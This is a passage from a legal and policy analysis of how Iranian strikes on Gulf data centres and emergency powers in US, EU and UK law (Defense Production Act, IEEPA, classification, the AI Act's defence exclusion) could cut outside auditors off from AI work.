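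Many data centres serve soldiers and civilians at once. If the military use meets the legal test for a military objective, the whole building becomes one, but lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must weigh damage to the civilian part. Suppose 5 per cent of a building's servers do military work. The United States and Israel hold that an attacker need not weigh damage to the other 95 per cent if it cannot strike the parts separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must weigh it, and must call off the strike if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. On either view, the attacker must consider deaths, injuries and damage to neighbouring buildings, but need not consider mere inconvenience, such as a banking app that stops working.

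The American position has a long history. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin's dataset of American airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018 shows that the United States struck a wide range of dual-use objects. They argue that American practice shapes the law for everyone, which makes it harder for Washington to object to the principle when Iran strikes a dual-use site. SMEX, a Beirut-based digital-rights group, takes the opposite position, that data centres should not be lawful targets. But it also urges governments and operators to take precautions to keep data centres from becoming lawful targets, which concedes that military use could make them so.

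Keeping military work in separate buildings would make civilian data centres safer, but it would probably weaken oversight of AI by putting more of the work under defence ministries.

### The UAE's redesign

The largest AI project in the region is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, leads the project with American partners. The first phase of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that included a map of its supposed construction site.

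On 11 September, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported that the UAE was quietly changing the design of its 26-square-kilometre AI campus. Four of the six people who spoke to the agency said the single campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering putting some of these underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also included missile and drone interceptors. The first phase would go ahead with some added protection.

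G42 neither confirmed nor denied the redesign, replying that work was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review" in line with security and resilience standards. Reuters could not find out how close the UAE was to a final plan or what the changes would cost, so the dispersed network is best treated as a likely proposal.

Dispersal makes training harder, because splitting one training run between distant sites requires very fast links and can slow it down. Each site also needs its own grid connection, and the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Dispersed sites are better suited to running finished models, because many separate groups of chips can answer users independently.

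Construction in the Gulf has continued since September, despite new threats. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and investors in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that he accused of helping to attack Iran. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found delays but no broad halt to projects worth more than $100 billion. G42's data-centre division told Bloomberg that Stargate UAE would deliver its first 200 megawatts in the last quarter of 2026. In early November, Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026) reported several new agreements between OpenAI and Abu Dhabi.

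Most of this optimism comes from companies and governments that want investors to stay calm. A consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about investing more in the region. The war has so far affected the design of Gulf data centres more than decisions about whether to build them, but it is hard to predict what companies will commit to next from projects already under contract.

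### What the attacks imply for oversight

No published account of the strikes mentions an interrupted frontier training run or an outside body monitoring AI work at the damaged sites. The reported outages affected banks, apps and other businesses. The effects on oversight described here are therefore inferences from what happened to ordinary computing.

An attack on a data centre could destroy the records of AI work stored there. If a developer had kept its training logs only in AWS's Bahrain region, they would now be unrecoverable. A second copy in another zone of the region would not have saved them, because the damage spread across zones. A copy abroad would have survived, but it would lack anything logged since its last update. Inspectors would also have trouble telling a real loss from a false claim of one. The public knows about the lost data in Bahrain mainly from Amazon's statements,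 and an AI developer could falsely claim that its records were lost in a burnt-out building that nobody can safely enter.

AI work can also move to another jurisdiction within days. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, the one terabyte of weights in the hypothetical model described earlier would take about 13 minutes to transfer, and its training data, at roughly four bytes a token, would take about 18 hours. Moving the training run is much harder than moving Careem's app was, because the developer would have to find some 20,000 suitable idle chips elsewhere. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips, so the developer could resume that work quickly.

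Only some legal powers would survive such a move. The European Commission's powers apply to models on the European market, so they would be the same whether the chips were in Abu Dhabi or Mumbai. An inspector whose right of entry came from an agreement with the UAE would have no such right in India. The inspector might not know where to ask for entry, because, as RUSI noted, most governments do not know in detail which services depend on which data centres.

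Some Gulf governments are considering "digital embassies", servers abroad that stay under the laws of the country that owns the data and deliberately limit the new host's access. Estonia keeps copies of government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that local officials cannot enter without Estonian approval, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). This makes sense for a population register. If a government used the same arrangement for AI training, the host country could not inspect the work, and the owner's regulator would be far away.

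Dispersed and buried sites would be harder to find and inspect. If the UAE divided its 5 gigawatts among ten sites of 500 megawatts, each could hold more than 300,000 chips at the power draw used earlier, enough to do the hypothetical training run many times over. Inspectors would have to visit all ten sites at about the same time, or the owner could move chips between visits. Putting a data centre underground hides the building from satellites, but not its power lines or waste heat. A tunnel could even help inspectors who know where it is, because it has few entrances for moving chips in or out.

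### Protecting a site and keeping it open to inspection

An Oracle executive said in October that the company was opening more data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia but was reluctant to say where they all were. "We don't want any bad actors to somehow figure it out," he told The National (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026). Inspectors need to know those locations too.

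Secrecy does little to protect the largest data centres. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told EnterpriseAM that data centres are "on Google Maps". Stargate UAE's exact location was not publicly known, but two people confirmed to Reuters that it was at the site marked on Iran's map, near an air base that hosts American troops. Its owners would therefore have lost little by giving an inspector the address.

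An inspector's file would contain much more than an address, though, because checking a data centre properly requires knowing which halls hold the chips, where the power comes in and how the cooling works. An attacker would want the same details to do the most damage with a few drones. If the file also listed the customers, it could show which buildings were used for military work and were therefore lawful targets. It could also show that a building was not used for military work, which might protect it from an attacker that cared about the law. A leak from the inspectorate could therefore be disastrous for some sites and harmless or even helpful for others.

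Blast-resistant concrete, anti-drone nets, interceptors and spare cooling units make a site safer without hiding anything from inspectors. Winter-Levy doubts that building in the Gulf will look as attractive once companies have paid for these protections. Hidden locations and secret customer lists are cheaper, so owners under financial pressure will be tempted to rely on secrecy, even though it makes oversight harder.

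The UAE already has a limited form of outside checking. In July the American Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which enforces export controls, eased the rules on technology exports to the country. The bureau keeps an export control officer there, who helps the Emirati authorities stop smugglers from diverting sensitive American technology. The officer is concerned with where the chips are and has no evident right to check what they compute. If the chips were dispersed, the officer would have more places to visit, and if commercial AI chips ended up in the same mountain as military data, the officer would probably need the armed forces' permission to count them.

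## How emergency powers in the United States can displace outside control of AI

A government can displace outside evaluators without damaging anything, by ordering a developer to use its computers for other work or by making the work secret. The American president has several powers that could be used this way. Congress wrote most of them for wars and embargoes, decades before anyone trained a large AI model, and no court has decided how far they apply to AI data centres. Four of the five powers below are statutes, and the fifth, classification, rests mainly on the president's own orders.

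| Power | What has to happen first | Who can check it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president judges an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense"; no declared emergency | Federal courts, if a company sues or refuses | Main powers lapse unless Congress renews them |
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | The president declares an emergency and names the statutes to be used | Congress, subject to the president's veto | After a year, unless the president renews it |
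| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | The president declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat, largely from abroad | Federal courts; Congress, subject to veto | With the emergency |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act (1934) | For wire networks, the president proclaims a war or threat of war | Congress; courts, mainly over compensation | At most six months after the war or threat ends |
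| Classification (Executive Order 13526, 2009) | An official finds that disclosure could damage national security | Mostly other officials; courts rarely | On a date the official sets, usually within 25 years |

### What the Defense Production Act can order

Title I of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War, lets the president require a company to perform defence contracts before all its other work. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls this queue-jumping and notes that the government regularly uses it, including for software. Commerce Department regulations rate such orders either DX or DO. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated work. A rated order to an AI developer would give the government priority access to a model or computing time that the developer already sells.

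Title I also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary, and make companies accept contracts. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper in the Korean War and to redirect vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic. It has hardly used the power otherwise, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, whom Rozenshtein cites. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market. AI chips would probably qualify as scarce.

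Title I of the Defense Production Act contains nothing about auditors. A priority order could take the computing time that an auditor needs. An allocation order might go further, because the government could make the untested claim that the conditions it may set include barring outsiders from a data-centre hall.

Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order risks a fine of up to 10,000 dollars, a year in prison, or both. A large developer could easily pay the fine, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

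Under section 707 of the Defense Production Act, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This protection was at issue when Eastern Air Lines sued the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas over airliners that arrived late during the Vietnam War. In 1976 a federal appeals court accepted that even informal government requests to put military work first could excuse the delay. An AI auditor would therefore struggle to recover damages from a developer that broke its contract with the auditor to comply with an order.

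Section 707 might also protect developers from state penalties. California can fine large developers that violate their own published safety frameworks. If a federal order forced a developer to do so, the developer could cite section 707 as a defense, though no court has ruled on such a case. That defense would not work against a fine from the European Commission.

The main powers of the Defense Production Act were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended them for ten weeks. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from August, moved the date to 11 December. Trump signed the stopgap law in early September; the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) gives the date as 2 September. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence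 production among the authorities the law extended. In October the administration was using the Act's funding powers to try to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

The power to issue new priority orders ends after 11 December unless Congress renews it again. Congress used to grant longer renewals, of five years in 2014 and six in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. Section 707 is permanent, so companies that obeyed earlier orders would keep their protection.

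Some members of Congress want narrower powers. Davidson (2026), a congressman from Ohio, proposed in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* that the president should need a declared emergency or disaster to control general civilian distribution, and should normally have to give up control after a year. The amendment would also have deleted the words "or appropriate", so that a priority order would have to be necessary for defence. But it would have let officials waive regulations to buy critical technologies faster. Those regulations give companies their main grounds for refusing an order, so an AI developer might have ended up with less protection than before.

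### How the same Act produced safety reports

The Defense Production Act can also strengthen oversight. Title VII allows the president to require companies to provide information, keep records and open their premises to inspection. Very few other American laws would let a federal official enter an AI data centre.

President Biden used Title VII in his October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required developers to report their training activities, the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and who held the model's weights and how those weights were protected. This requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters theoretically capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. The White House said in January 2024 that it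 had begun compelling developers to report. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The earlier hypothetical training run would have fallen below both thresholds. It used 6 × 10^25 operations, and its 20,000 chips could perform about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, a fifth of the threshold for clusters. The thresholds targeted models larger than any developer had publicly described at the time.

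Biden's rule was still stronger in some ways than the voluntary review that Trump set up in June 2026, because it was compulsory and covered training as well as finished models. Republicans called it overreach. Title VII doesn't require a declared emergency, so a president could restore the rule fairly quickly and could add visits by inspectors.

However, those inspectors would work for the president. The Act restricts disclosure of confidential information that companies hand over, so the public might learn little from the reports. Title VII would help if a developer were hiding a dangerous result from the government. But if the government were running a project it did not want outsiders to check, the same officials would control both the project and the reports.

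### Declared emergencies and foreign threats

The National Emergencies Act sets out how the president declares an emergency, which makes available well over a hundred powers in other statutes. The Act itself gives the president no authority over companies. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. After the Supreme Court ruled against this kind of legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress changed the Act so that a resolution has to go to the president for signature. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to fund a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. Annual expiry has not been much of a limit either, because presidents can renew an emergency, and they have renewed the one over Iran every year since 1979.

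The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis of most American sanctions. Once the president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the government can investigate, block or prohibit dealings in property that a foreign country or national has an interest in. It can also require people to keep records and hand them over.

A president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to shut out a foreign auditor, for example by forbidding American developers to give a particular British or Emirati evaluator access to their systems. As a partial precedent, Trump used IEEPA in 2025 to impose sanctions on judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court, whose work he objected to.

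An American auditor would be harder to exclude than a foreign one, because an order under IEEPA has to concern foreign property or interests. The government might argue that a foreign fund's shares in the developer were enough, but that argument is untested for AI and a court might well find it unconvincing. IEEPA would also be an awkward way to override a safety commitment. The statute includes the words "direct and compel", but presidents have mostly used it to stop people doing things. The statute has no provision for security clearances.

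The statute exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, from most controls. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok. Published model weights might be exempt too, though no court has ruled on this. In June 2026 the government cut foreign nationals off from two Claude models using export controls, which come under a separate law.

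### Taking over communications networks

Section 706 of the Communications Act would affect the link between a site and its monitors. If the president proclaims a war or threat of war, the government can close wire facilities or take control of them, but must compensate the owners. Congress extended the section from radio to wire networks in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor.

The statutory definition of wire communication probably covers internet cables and exchanges. It is less clear whether a building full of AI chips counts as a communications facility. No president has tried to use section 706 on the internet, so both points are untested.

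Closing a cable under Section 706 would cut off remote monitoring. Fail-open chips, which keep running when they lose contact with the monitor, would run unmonitored, while fail-closed chips would stop, including those doing ordinary commercial work. The closure would not dismiss auditors or cancel safety commitments, and an auditor who lived near the site could still visit it. Section 706 does not provide a way to restrict a project to people with security clearances, although military staff at a network facility might impose their own entry rules.

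### Classification

The government can classify information without an emergency. Under Executive Order 13526, an authorised official can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls, if the official can identify the damage that disclosure might do. The government does not normally own, produce or control a private developer's model, so it would first have to acquire control of the information, for example through a contract or a joint project.

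Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapons information is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen produces it. Congress has not passed an equivalent law for AI.

Once a project is classified, everyone on it needs a security clearance and an official reason to know about the work. Clearances often take months, and foreign nationals are generally ineligible. An outside evaluator could therefore lose access on the first day, even with its contract still in force. Of all the powers described here, classification is the surest way to remove an auditor. A developer's safety commitments would still stand, but the public could not tell whether the developer was keeping them.

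Challenging the refusal of a security clearance is difficult. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a board hearing federal employment disputes could not review the merits of a clearance decision, and lower courts have since been reluctant to do so. Executive Order 13526 prohibits officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or spare themselves embarrassment, but outsiders cannot easily enforce that ban because they do not know what the information is.

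Some oversight would remain. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, have staff with security clearances, and the armed services and intelligence committees of Congress can receive classified briefings. But both may have little technical knowledge of AI, and they generally cannot publish what they find.

The government could combine these powers by placing a priority order for classified work. The Defense Production Act has not been tested as a way to force an unwilling company through the clearance process. Many developers would not need to be forced, because they already have cleared staff and want defence contracts.

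### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Under its contract with the company, the Pentagon had agreed not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until that Friday to accept those terms. Pentagon officials argued that the law already governed what the military did and that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations.

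The threat's legal basis was uncertain and depended largely on what the Pentagon wanted. Rozenshtein thought it most likely wanted the existing model without the contractual limits. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, since the weights would be identical. Anthropic could reply that it did not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. Under the regulations, a company can normally reject a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought neither side was certain to win, though the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

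Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions would have been harder to justify, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some agencies believe the Act lets the government make companies supply things they do not ordinarily make, but Baker found no clear statement of this in the text. Anthropic could also have argued that its training choices were a form of speech. The government's best reply was that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology.

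The same reasoning bears on a model that a developer has trained but is holding back for safety tests. The developer could reject the order on the grounds that it does not yet supply the model to anyone. That would be a respectable argument, but the Commerce Department could override the rejection, and the developer would then have to go to court.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, but the government did not carry out its threat. Instead, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. These laws let the government exclude a supplier it considers a security danger. They are not emergency powers, and they cannot force a company to do any work. Rozenshtein had pointed out before the deadline that it is hard to call a company a supply-chain risk while claiming that national defence requires its product.

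Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked one designation and Trump's instruction to the agencies. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for disagreeing in public. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but was unwilling to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict. Neither ruling was a final decision on whether the designations were lawful.

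The appeals court's reasoning matters for any future crisis because the court gave the existence of a war considerable weight against Anthropic's losses. An auditor seeking access to a military project in wartime would face the same difficulty, usually with less money at stake.

No outside auditor enforced Anthropic's two limits, so the dispute was not strictly about oversight. But it showed that a company can keep a safety commitment under pressure from the Pentagon if it accepts losing government business. Rozenshtein argued that Congress should have set the rules for military AI instead of leaving them to a contract dispute.

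### The reported discussions about Nvidia

In November 2026 The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Pentagon head Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the Defense Production Act to press Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. Huang had resigned on 12 November, amid an inquiry into a foreign intelligence effort to target him. The board reinstated him on 23 November.

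The Act gives the president no power to appoint a chief executive. According to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*, the idea was to threaten to make Nvidia shift more production to military projects, which would cut its profits.

The Pentagon denied the whole account. Cook (2026), in *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*, reported that an official told Newsweek the conversations "never happened" and that neither Hegseth, Feinberg nor the under secretary for research had made any such proposal. Both the official and the Post's sources were anonymous. The Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* reported that it was unclear whether the idea had reached Trump, and that a person familiar with the board's thinking said the directors had not seen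 the talks as a threat.

No one disputes that the administration pressed for Huang's return, since Trump said publicly that he had "convinced" the board. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Post that the Act did not support tying Nvidia up in government contracts and that export controls would work better.

A weak legal threat can still succeed. Baker has written that "sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage". If officials did discuss the idea, no judge could have considered it, because the board gave way before anyone issued an order. A developer's board might drop an outside evaluator under similar pressure, and the public record would show only an ordinary business decision.

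### What the courts have allowed

The main legal limit on emergency orders comes from the Supreme Court's ruling in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because he feared that a strike would cut off weapons for the Korean War. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to do so. Congress had considered giving presidents such a power in 1947 and decided against it.

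Courts still use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952). A president has the most power when acting with Congress's authorisation and the least when acting against its expressed will. If Congress has been silent, the president's power is uncertain and may depend on events.

*Youngstown* gives little help against an ordinary priority order, since Congress has authorised such orders. It would help much more if a president took over an AI data centre, because Congress let the Defense Production Act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953. A clause in the Selective Service Act does still allow the government to take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces, though. The clause refers to articles and materials, and its application to AI computing is untested.

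Under Jackson's test, a statutory right of access would protect AI evaluators better than a promise in a contract or in the White House Accord. A president who shut the evaluators out would be acting against a decision of Congress, and would need another statute that allowed it.

The Supreme Court has since ruled both for and against presidents' use of emergency powers. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), it upheld orders that cancelled American companies' court-ordered holds on Iranian assets and suspended their claims, as part of a deal to free hostages in Tehran. That emergency settlement overrode private legal rights, and a future one might override an auditor's contract in the same way. In February 2026 the Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs by six votes to three, holding that IEEPA did not authorise them. Rozenshtein expects similar scepticism if the government claims sweeping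 powers over AI from vague wording in the Defense Production Act. But only three of the six justices in the tariff majority relied on the doctrine he cites, which requires Congress to speak clearly when it delegates very large powers.

Even a successful lawsuit takes time. The steel case moved unusually fast, but it still took eight weeks from seizure to final judgment, by which time the hypothetical training run would have been more than half finished. Anthropic waited nearly four weeks for its first injunction. A court can sometimes issue a temporary restraining order within days, so a company facing criminal penalties would probably obey under protest and request one immediately. An outside auditor might first have to persuade the court that it had a right to sue.

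### A priority order during an outside evaluation

Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips. It uses 12,000 for its own training and rents 6,000 to customers, and an outside evaluator has the other 2,000 for 40 days to test a new model before release. On day 10, the Pentagon places a DO-rated order for the use of 15,000 chips for 30 days, starting on day 20. The developer already sells this kind of computing, so it has no good reason to reject the order and accepts it.

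Under the Commerce Department's regulations, the developer must rearrange its other work only as far as necessary to deliver on time. That leaves 5,000 chips, and the developer chooses which unrated work to keep. It could let the evaluator continue and give the remaining 3,000 chips to customers. But customers pay for their chips, and the evaluator may not, so the developer has a commercial reason to end the evaluation and blame the Pentagon. If the evaluator sued, the developer would plead section 707. The evaluator would answer that enough chips remained for the tests, and it is hard to say who would win.

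If the Pentagon ordered all 20,000 chips, the evaluation would have to stop half finished on day 20 and could resume on day 50. In the meantime, the evaluator could still read old logs and interview staff if its contract allowed it. If the military work was classified, guards would keep evaluators without clearance away from the chips, and those evaluators could not read the logs from those 30 days afterwards.

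When the evaluation resumed, the evaluator would first need to know whether the model had changed. It could compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the weights, on day 20 and again on day 50. Matching hashes would show that the weights were the same, so the first 20 days of results would still be valid, but the evaluator would need other evidence to tell whether somebody had copied the weights or run the model on military tasks during the break.

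The order for chips would not force the developer to release the model early, so the developer could keep a promise to wait for the results. An order for the model itself would directly conflict with that promise. The developer could reject that order on the ground that it did not yet supply the model, and the Commerce Department would then have to decide whether to insist.

The government could protect the evaluation by giving it a rating too. If the Commerce Department's AI testing centre commissioned the tests under a DO rating, the developer would have to prioritise whichever rated job was due first. The Pentagon could still take the chips with a DX order, which outranks a DO order. To rate the tests at all, the Commerce Department would need to accept that testing AI counts as national defence. The Act's definition includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agency could make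 that argument, but none is known to have tried.

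## Defence and emergency exemptions in European, British, Chinese and Taiwanese law

Governments outside the United States can also use the law to move AI work out of civilian oversight. A standing exemption permanently leaves some work outside a law, usually because the work is military, while an emergency derogation temporarily suspends a rule. A ministry may only have to treat work as defence to use an exemption, and often nobody has to tell the regulator. A derogation normally requires a request, a decision or a public announcement, so the regulator knows which power it has lost.

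There is no public record of a government using any of the laws below to keep an inspector away from AI work, so the effects they would have on AI oversight are inferred from their wording.

### The defence exclusion in the EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The EU revised much of the Act in July 2026 but left this exclusion unchanged, as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an unofficial text of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows. The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as armies. It also covers a system, such as an American targeting service, that is not sold in Europe but whose output a European army uses.

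The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption in the Act itself is broader, because it also depends on how a system is used. According to Recital 24 of the Act's explanatory preamble, as reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX, a system sold to civilians is outside the Act when an army uses it, even if nobody has modified it. Recitals do not bind courts, but judges rely on them to interpret the articles.

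The same recital, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, bases the exclusion on the EU's treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and on lawmakers' view that public international law is a better framework for military AI. But international law has no inspectorate for military AI, so a system outside the Act's scope has no other outside inspector.

Nobody has to apply for the exclusion or register the system. A regulator that heard about the work could still dispute whether the exclusion applies. Its best argument would rest on the word "exclusively", since the Act applies to a system that an army shares with the ordinary police. That argument is harder to make when the work concerns terrorism or sabotage, which both police and intelligence services deal with. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law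 (IViR), says national security is hard to separate from public security and argues that the exclusion contravenes earlier EU case law. In 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law still applied when a state ordered telecoms companies to hand over data for national security. A future ruling could narrow the AI Act's exclusion in the same way, though probably not within the first months of a crisis.

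### A general-purpose model with civilian and military users

The Act distinguishes an AI system, meaning the working product, from the model inside it. The defence exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only systems, whereas the research exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) mention both systems and models. Suppose a developer sells a chatbot across Europe and also supplies the underlying model to a defence ministry, which runs it on its own servers. The developer therefore keeps its duties for the model as long as it sells the model to civilians. The Commission can also still evaluate the model under Article 92, including through a programming interface or the source code, but it cannot examine what the ministry does with its own copy.

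The law is less clear if the developer trains a separate version for the ministry alone. The Commission could argue that the exclusion does not mention models and that selling one to a ministry is an ordinary commercial supply. The ministry could reply that Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security, whichever company they entrust with the work. The ministry would probably have the stronger case, because it could use the model only inside a system that the Act excludes. If the ministry trained its own model and supplied it to nobody, the duties for general-purpose models would not apply, because they depend on somebody placing the model on the market.

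Article 2(8) makes relabelling easier by excluding research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A developer could train a model for months and decide only at the end whether it was a civilian or a military product.

A government in a hurry might well have the developer run the model internally, which raises the related problem of whether the EU AI Act covers in-house use. Regulators can argue that it does, because "putting into service" includes a company's own use of a system in the EU. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) sets out four readings of Article 2(1) that would bring internal use within the Act, and tests them against objections based partly on the research exclusions. Those readings would be of little help to regulators if the in-house work were exclusively military.

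The July amendments gave the Commission's AI Office a right of entry that the articles on general-purpose models do not include. Article 75a, added by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets the AI Office's officials enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. This applies, with some exceptions, to systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It also applies to AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The officials can enter premises "of the operator concerned", so a developer that rents its chips might object that the data centre belongs to another company.

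The AI Office has no police of its own. If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must help, calling the police if necessary. National authorities must also assist when an inspection involves a public body's data or AI system. This works well against an uncooperative company, but if a member state's defence ministry had taken over the site, the AI Office would be asking that state to act against its own ministry. The state could also rely on Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it withhold information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests.

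### The Council of Europe's exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a state need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it still respects international law and its own democratic institutions. The article also excludes matters of national defence, without that condition.

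An intelligence agency's AI work therefore remains subject to other human rights treaties, which a court may be able to enforce. But the convention does not require a state to tell anyone that it is using the national security exemption, or to stop using it by a particular date. A state could sign the convention and then move its most advanced AI project to its defence ministry without breaching it.

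### Article 46 and urgent use of high-risk systems

Article 46 of the AI Act is a derogation, in the strict sense, from the rule that high-risk systems must normally pass a conformity assessment before anyone sells or uses them. High-risk systems include some of those that manage electricity grids or screen job applicants. The assessment checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, record-keeping and human supervision. Recital 130 justifies the derogation by saying that society may sometimes need new technology quickly.

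A national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale, can authorise a particular high-risk system before its assessment is complete. It can do so only in response to a justified request and for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authorisation is valid only in that country and for a limited period, while the assessment goes ahead without undue delay. The authority must also conclude that the system still meets the Act's substantive requirements.

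The authority must inform the Commission and the other member states, though it can leave out sensitive operational data about police work. If none of them objects within 15 calendar days of receiving the information, the authorisation counts as justified. If one objects, the Commission consults the national authority and the companies involved, then decides whether the authorisation is justified. If the Commission finds it unjustified, the authority must withdraw it.

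In the most urgent cases, police or civil protection authorities can start using a system without permission, but they must ask for it during use or soon after. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard all the results. That may be hard in practice, since deleting a system's output will not undo an arrest it helped police decide to make.

Article 46 hinders outside inspectors far less than the defence exclusion does. It does not suspend the Commission's powers over general-purpose models or the AI Office's right of entry. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, so postponing it would not exclude an independent assessor. Article 46 also has little to suspend until the main high-risk duties apply, which the July amendments delayed to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

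### Thirty days at a time in Britain

Britain has no general AI statute, and its AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with the developers. A government using emergency powers would therefore have few AI inspection powers to suspend, but it could take over the computers that run the models or forbid inspection visits.

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* allows ministers to make emergency regulations when a war, a terrorist threat or some other event threatens serious damage to the UK. The damage can include disruption of energy supplies or communications, and the event can happen abroad. The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen, and the regulations must be urgently needed. Normally the monarch makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting might cause serious damage.

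The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. They can requisition or confiscate property (with or without compensation), ban travel to a particular place, and "disapply or modify an enactment". A minister could use these powers to take over a data centre and close the area around it. If Parliament had by then created an AI inspectorate with a right of entry, the regulations could suspend that right.

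Each measure in the regulations must be appropriate and proportionate to the emergency, and the regulations cannot amend the Human Rights Act or Part 2 itself. Ministers must consider the importance of letting Parliament and the higher courts hold proceedings about the regulations. They must also put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Parliament must be recalled if it is due to be away for more than five days. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

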